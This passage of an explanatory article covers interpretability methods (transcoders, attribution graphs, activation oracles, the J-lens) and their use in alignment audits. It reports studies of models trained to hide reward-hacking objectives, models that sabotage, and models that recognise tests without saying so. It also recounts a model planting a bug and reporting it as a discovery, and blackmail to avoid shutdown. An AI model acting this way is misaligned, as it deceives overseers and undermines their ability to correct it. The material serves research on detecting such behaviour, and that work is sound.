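SAE features are hard to link across an MLP layer. A feature before the layer affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response also depends on the rest of its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. We can't tell from this whether the first feature would activate the second on other prompts, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

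They therefore replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the layer's output from its input:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - (b + Dz) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + c)$$

The features now do the layer's work, so there are no neurons left to trace through. A feature in one transcoder adds its decoder direction to the residual stream, and a feature in a later transcoder reads the stream with its encoder direction. If both are at the same token, the direct contribution of the source feature $s$ to the target feature $t$ is

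$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder direction and $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction. In words, the contribution is the source's activation times the weight that connects its decoder to the target's encoder.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has the decoder direction (0.5, 0, 1) and a "say Austin" feature has the encoder direction (0.5, 1, 0). The weight between them is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If "Texas" has an activation of 4, it contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 to "say Austin". On a prompt where its activation is 2, it contributes 0.5, but the weight is still 0.25.

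The target's total input is the sum of all such contributions. If other features add 0.5 and the threshold is 1.2, "say Austin" becomes active with a total of 1.5. Without "Texas", the total would be 0.5 and "say Austin" would stay inactive.

Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

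### The replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this to whole models. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With ordinary transcoders, a concept that persists through the model can appear as a long chain of near-copies. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path had seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in layer 1.

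This makes the graph much easier to read, but the original model may pass the signal from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it does, their simpler graph would misdescribe the mechanism.

Swapping all the MLP layers for the transcoder's reconstructions gives us a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues' best one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test excluded the easiest cases. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a cross-layer transcoder built by Goodfire, an interpretability company, with 79 features active at a time.

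A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model with two corrections:

- **Error nodes.** At every token and layer, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.
- **Frozen attention.** They record how much each attention head took from each position in the original run, and hold those weights fixed. They also fix the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to keep them at a similar scale.

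Freezing attention makes the movement of information between tokens linear, so the edge formula also works for features at different positions. The weight then includes every route through the attention heads. If a head copies the "Texas" direction unchanged but takes only half its input from the "Texas" feature's position, the contribution in our example falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on its prompt because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss. Matching outputs therefore aren't evidence that the two models work the same way. Two functions can agree at one point and respond quite differently to a change in input, as the three functions in the attribution section did.

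An attribution graph shows the tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs, with arrows for the contributions between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group features with similar roles by hand. Researchers can also use neurons as the nodes, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does.

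A graph is a hypothesis about the original model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe link scores as a way to choose candidates, which researchers must then test by editing the model.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

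In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to output the name of a capital. This group and the "Texas" group both activate "say Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut.

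Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they tested the graph on the original model:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a completion that isn't a capital |
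| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a matching prompt about Oakland. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed stronger edits.

The swap is the most convincing of these tests. If the model had only used the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", changing the state would not have produced the new state's capital. The suppression tests add evidence that the features were already in use, although they push the features to negative values instead of stopping at zero. Some changes in other features are guaranteed because the edit holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which forces direct effects before that layer to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answers.

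Unlike a probe, the graph showed the "Texas" step without labelled examples, along with where the step came from and what it affected. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) mention in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that circuits for such two-step questions look similar in Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to write most of the line before choosing a rhyming word at the end.

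The graph instead showed important features at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", two words that could end the next line. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word. They also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features that are active before comparisons.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

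In a random sample of 25 poems, they added either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. With "green" added after a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The suppression test is better evidence of what the model normally does, because it suppressed "rabbit" when it was already active.

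Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that Anthropic released in May 2025 for making these graphs on open-weight models. Hanna and Ameisen used the software to look for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions. In forward planning, a feature for a future word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the feature also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word.

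Researchers found a simple kind of planning in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun to choose the article. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely.

In the couplets, by contrast, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 14-billion-parameter model end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from the second lines written with this change and from those written without it, and had the model complete both sets while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each set, so the change had not made the model write lines that led up to the new rhyme any better.

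These results don't contradict the ones from Claude, which is a different model. Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of local planning in the larger Qwen models, for short phrases such as "in the night". But evidence that a model chose a rhyme early doesn't show that it composes the line around that rhyme.

### How often a graph explains an answer

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these describe only a small part of what the model did.

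Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of edits. For pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. When they made the same edits in the local replacement model and in the original, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for short paths than for long ones.

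Two other scores measure how much of a graph comes from error nodes. Completeness is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes counting more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. Suppose a token affects a feature, which affects the answer, and errors supply 20% of the input at each step. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because the errors accumulate along the path.

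*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that a new cross-layer transcoder has a completeness of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617, while separate transcoders in each layer have a replacement score of 0.577. With the cross-layer transcoder, about 38% of the influence on the output therefore still starts from error nodes, which nobody can interpret and which have no inputs to trace.

Error nodes can leave the most important part of a computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for password-stealing software, disguising the request with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

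Grouping features by hand adds another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into many narrower features. Researchers have to assemble a group with that label themselves, and it may need different features for the next prompt.

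The graphs also leave out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude made up an answer about someone, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

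### Why attention moved the information

Because attention is frozen, a graph can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that part of the prompt. For some prompts, that is what most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the prompt but did not show how the model had picked that option.

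Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A head's attention score depends on the vector at the position that is looking, $x_q$, and the vector at the position it might look at, $x_k$. If we write both as sums of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

$$x_q^T M x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i \, g_j \,(d_i^T M d_j) + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

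Here $M$ is a matrix from the head's weights, and $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the feature values at the two positions. A large term means that its pair of features contributed strongly to the head's attention.

In the history question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, and responded more strongly when other features indicated that the model had to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C, which changed the model's choice. They could not fully trace how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

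In another case, Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected it to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input that determined where these heads attended was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

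The same heads seemed to check simple sums. Feature extraction was meant to provide findings like this, which the researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for.

One drawback of the method is that links through MLP layers again depend on the prompt, because Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream to work out which head carried each link. A head also divides its attention among all positions, so a list of pairs for one position doesn't directly explain why the head ignored the others. Neuronpedia now offers another tool, from the research group OpenMOSS, that adds attention to attribution graphs.

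### Reading the weights without a prompt

Each graph so far explains one answer to one prompt. But the weight of 0.25 between "Texas" and "say Austin" was the same on every prompt, so a list of all such weights might seem to show the model's general procedures.

Ameisen and colleagues had some success tracing arithmetic through the weights between features. They found that features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and from features for adding a number ending in 7 to one ending in 8. But they had included only features that are active on two-digit sums. Across all features, many of the largest weights connected features with no clear relation to each other.

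They attributed this to interference. Feature directions overlap, so the weight between two features can be large even if it serves no purpose in the model. If the two features are never active together, that weight has no effect. Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly its features are active together removed many of the strange connections. But this can also remove real connections, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time as it.

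In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied the problem in a one-layer model that can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the output with the largest direct weight from "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Tokens need no interpretation, so a badly extracted feature can't explain this weight. It is a side effect of the model having to represent 4,096 possible tokens in 256 dimensions.

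A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the model's loss. The "utions" weight was slightly harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model usually override its effect.

The size of a weight did not reliably indicate whether it was helpful. The largest weights were sensible and helpful for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, they linked to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness worked better because the great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, though harmful ones remained in the middle of the range.

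Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights, so keeping 15% of them still leaves about 50 million. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model had parameters, badly hurt performance. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights were helpful on average, though many only slightly. Turner and colleagues conclude that better ways of identifying interference would not make the model much simpler, and that researchers need to find different components in which fewer connections matter.

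## Finding unexpected behaviour with features

Researchers use an attribution graph to explain an answer they have already chosen to study. Developers also want to find behaviour that nobody has thought to test for, and Peng and colleagues expect features to be most useful for this.

A search with features usually has four steps:

1. Choose two things to compare. They can be one model before and after finetuning, run on the same prompts, or two collections of text run through the same model.
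2. Average each feature's activation on both sides and subtract.
3. Rank the features by the difference and read the descriptions of those at the top.
4. Turn the descriptions into a hypothesis about behaviour, and test it by other means, such as steering or new prompts.

Suppose finetuning raises the average activation of a "sarcasm" feature from 0.1 to 0.6 and that of a "punctuation" feature from 3.0 to 3.1. The punctuation feature is far more active in both models, but the sarcasm feature ranks higher because its average rose by 0.5, compared with 0.1 for punctuation. Subtracting one model's averages from the other's filters out the many features that are active on almost any text.

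### Bad advice and a toxic persona

The best-known search of this kind concerned emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that finetuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on bad car advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money.

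To find out why, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers through the model before and after finetuning, compared the activations, and kept 1,000 features whose activation had increased. They then steered with each one and found ten that made the original model misaligned when added and made the finetuned models behave better when subtracted, with no more than 10% of answers becoming incoherent.

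The most effective feature is active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several others concern sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, including some who would give terrible advice. They suggest that finetuning on bad advice strengthens these characters, including their other traits, because they make the training answers more likely. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on the SAE. Reasoning models that had been rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

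The ranking would not have been enough without steering, because none of the nine features that increased most were among the ten that best controlled the behaviour. The highest-ranked of those ten was the toxic persona feature, in tenth place, and the other nine were between 31st and 573rd.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the finetuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

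However, Wang and colleagues already knew what the misbehaviour was, and had prompts to elicit it and a grader to detect it. When they repeated the ranking using only the finetuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone reading the 100 descriptions might well have noticed them, but Wang and colleagues did not test how to pick out the harmful features without knowing the behaviour. They also point out that a short, narrow finetuning run changes little else in the model. The study is therefore strong evidence that features can help explain unexpected behaviour that has already been observed, but weaker evidence that they can reveal behaviour nobody has noticed.

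In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Finetuning also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, which ranking features only by how much they increased would miss. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to the causal features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

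### Comparing two models with one dictionary

Wang and colleagues could use a single SAE because the two versions of GPT-4o were so similar. After longer training, a dictionary learned from one model may fit the other badly. A crosscoder avoids this by learning from both models at once. It encodes a pair of activations, one from each model on the same token, as a single list of feature values $z$, and then decodes that list separately for each model:

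$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + D^{\text{base}} z, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + D^{\text{chat}} z$$

Each feature therefore has two directions, and researchers compare their lengths. If a feature's direction has length zero in the base model but not in the chat model, they call the feature "chat-only". Such a feature seems to represent something the model learned when it was finetuned for conversation.

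*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that most chat-only features from crosscoders trained with an L1 penalty may not really be chat-only. One reason is the shrinkage described earlier, which here shortens a feature's direction in each model. Suppose a feature's direction should have length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If the penalty takes 0.1 off each length, they become 0.9 and zero, so the feature looks chat-only.

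A feature can also look new because the crosscoder uses other features to rebuild the same information in the base model. BatchTopK crosscoders, which have no L1 penalty, are less prone to both errors. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), designed for narrow finetuning, also uses BatchTopK. It notes that standard crosscoder training does nothing to keep features exclusive to one model. Researchers who find a chat-only feature still have to check that the base model lacks it.

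### An auditing game

An auditing game is a more direct test of discovery. One team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first well-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. These biases included giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate and answers that recommended bottled water. The model also hid this objective from users. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

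Four teams are too few to show which tools determined the result, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. So in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers had AI agents play it many times. Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent used the interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

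Single agents won 13% of the time and often failed because they fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. The researchers concluded that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to winning. But they had developed the agents on this game, so the results may not carry over to other games.

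### Comparing the outputs instead

Anyone who can get answers from two models can have a language model read them and list the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this with a search using features in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 prompts from real users. For the feature method, they ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers. For the baseline, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar descriptions. They then tested the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts.

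Both methods found that one model had learned to give harmful financial advice. Their hypotheses were about equally accurate and interesting, but those from the feature method tended to describe details of the text. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline found that the newer one "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the feature method found more pipe and hyphen characters. The share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, so both were right. For the financial model, only the baseline found that finetuning had shortened the average answer from 496 tokens to 68.

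*Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) similarly found that the two methods revealed different things when applied to models trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Features revealed role-playing, garbled output and language switching, while a language model that summarised the games found strategic behaviour and bugs in the environment.

Neither of Kempf and colleagues' methods found that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption almost never appeared in its answers. To detect such an assumption, researchers need the model's own activations, which the feature method in this study didn't use.

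### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens in its prompt and add an activation vector $v$ to the residual stream at each placeholder, scaled to match the length of the vector $h$ already there:

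$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle receives activations, followed by a question in ordinary language, such as whether the text was positive. It learns from about a million examples of answering questions about hidden instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the tokens that the activations came from. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on a single high-end GPU. The oracle can also answer questions that were not in its training data, including questions about finetuned versions of the model.

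Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to keep a secret. When the secret was a word that the model hinted at but never said, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle also beat SAEs at finding a hidden assumption about the user's gender, where they had been the best interpretability method. On two of the three kinds of secret, it did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's outputs.

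Oracles often guess wrong, and they don't indicate their confidence or reveal the computation behind an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, and so find nothing that a reader of the text would miss. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues finetuned models on facts about invented people, gave them only a name, and asked the oracle about the person's favourite food and other details. The oracles were right about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for copies of the open-weight models without this finetuning. Oracles can therefore recover some information that isn't in the text, but not reliably.

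### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) translates an activation into a list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later on. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much a small change in each number of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would change each number in the last layer. The researchers average this table over positions and 1,000 prompts, then apply the matrix $W_U$ that normally turns the last layer into scores for tokens:

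$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. If an activation would raise the score of "fake" in most contexts, "fake" will appear in the readout even when the model is about to write something else. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to activations from the middle layers, as if those layers used the same directions as the last layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the logit lens mainly estimates the next token, whereas the J-lens captures an activation's wider influence on the output.

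The J-lens needs no dictionary or descriptions, so it takes much less computation than an SAE. But it can name only concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to put together. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are related. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers also make no sense.

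In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens. They found that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average, so they group similar activations, compute a separate Jacobian for each group, and learn weights that mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer, and in their tests it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original version.

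The researchers also applied the original J-lens to the model from the auditing game. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a version trained without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model. The researchers knew which words to count, though. An auditor would have seen them among more prominent words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", and would have had to work out what they meant.

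A second test shows why such words need careful interpretation. A model was first trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On ordinary coding requests, its readouts contained words such as "secretly" and "trick". But these words were already common before the reinforcement learning began, so they may partly reflect how the documents described the model, and not only a learned tendency to deceive.

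### Before a model is released

AI developers publish system cards reporting the tests they ran on a model before release. These tests rely mainly on transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the UK AI Security Institute asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested during the conversation only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. From the transcripts alone, the newer model would have seemed less aware of being tested.

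Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) explain that researchers at Anthropic typically find a transcript with worrying behaviour, look for the important SAE features active in it, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. For the Opus 4.6 system card, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. Because this procedure starts with a transcript, the features mostly help to explain behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

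Starting with the features is difficult partly because there are so many of them. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer has 25,000 feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore tried averaging the residual stream over all tokens in a message and training an SAE on the averages. This turn-averaged SAE gives 50 active features for the whole answer.

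In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model comparing both kinds of feature chose the turn-averaged ones as a full description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to identify the message from ten candidates, it was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. Averaging makes a transcript quicker to survey but loses detail.

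The J-lens has provided the clearest cases of activations revealing something that a transcript did not. During an audit of Opus 4.5, the auditor gave the model made-up search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model didn't mention these results and instead reported invented progress in interpretability. The J-lens readout over the search results was dominated by "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attack. From the transcript alone, the model could have appeared to be hiding bad news about Anthropic.

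In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the J-lens readout when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before the model wrote anything about deception. The transcript also showed the misconduct, so the J-lens mainly provided an earlier sign of it.

The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout early on. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the rate at which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. So recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour, although it still didn't attempt blackmail in 93% of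 the runs with those directions removed.

Transcripts can also contain more evidence than auditors manage to use. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to openly sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human reviewer correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores flagged only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts had nearly always noted the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries. A better way of sorting the transcripts would have been enough to catch these models without using features.

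### Do the tools help an auditor?

*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison so far. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to stop the model from confessing to it, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

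The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best three tools needed no access to the target model's activations. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the target and returned all the results. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the target had to continue plain text, 53.2% when it had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when it had to continue from a given opening. Activation oracles were among the best tools that used activations, and did better than conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

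SAEs did help in one case, where the model was biased against laws regulating AI. The table shows how often the agent discovered this in the version trained on documents describing the bias, with the milder training against confession:

| Tools | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Varied openings for the model to continue | 15 |
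| Varied plain text for the model to continue | 15 |

Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. There the SAE found an equally relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and puzzles and missed the cheating. Relevant features therefore help only if the investigator can use them to form the right hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better.

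The SAE tool also listed the most active features on 50 general prompts without subtracting their activity in the original Llama, a comparison that had worked well for Wang and colleagues. The result is therefore evidence against using an SAE to inspect a single model, but much weaker evidence against using one to compare a model before and after finetuning. That comparison should be unusually easy on these models, because narrow finetuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations.

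Evaluation awareness has proved harder to detect. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign marks the prompts that the model recognised as tests, so researchers can check other methods against it. The team tried ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and activation oracles, all built on the original model and applied before the sign appeared. None consistently beat chance, and the team did not test SAEs.

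The finetuned model mostly relied on obvious cues. With a system prompt that only gave its fictional name, it produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 2.6% of harmful requests from a standard safety test. The sign may mark something closer to "this is an exam question" than to a general suspicion of being tested, and readouts for words like "fake" might not detect this. In Sonnet 4.5, removing such words changed the model's average behaviour over 180 runs of a scenario the researchers knew was a test. Monitoring individual conversations requires a method that works when nobody knows whether the model has recognised a test.

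## What a feature dictionary misses or distorts

A feature dictionary can reliably show that a concept is absent only if it has a feature for every important concept and each feature is active whenever its concept is present. SAEs fall short of this in several ways, so an auditor who finds no active deception feature in a transcript can't safely conclude that the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

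### Information in the reconstruction error

Researchers can measure how much an SAE loses by replacing an activation with its reconstruction during a run and checking how much worse the model predicts the next token. A common score, "loss recovered", is 100% if the prediction loss matches the original model's and 0% if it matches the loss after setting the activation to zero.

This scale can make the damage look small. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.3, and zeroing the activation raises it to 12. The SAE then recovers (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2.0) = 97% of the loss. Suppose also that training can't bring the loss below 1.7, and that the excess over 1.7 halves with every hundredfold increase in training compute. The reconstruction doubles the excess from 0.3 to 0.6, so the model predicts text only as well as one trained with a hundredth of the compute.

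*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) made this kind of estimate for real models and found that inserting one of the best SAEs then available at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on scaling SAEs, agreed that comparing with a zeroed activation gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, so the conversion into computation is only rough.

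The error also has structure. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Engels and colleagues, who could predict much of the error by applying a linear formula to the original activation. Shrinkage could explain some of this, since it reduces every feature's value in a regular way. But the error contains concepts too. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error.

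Larger dictionaries therefore reduce the error, but Nanda and colleagues see no sign that it will go away. The other remedy is to add the error back, as researchers do when they steer with a feature or draw an attribution graph. This preserves the model's behaviour but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

### Rare concepts

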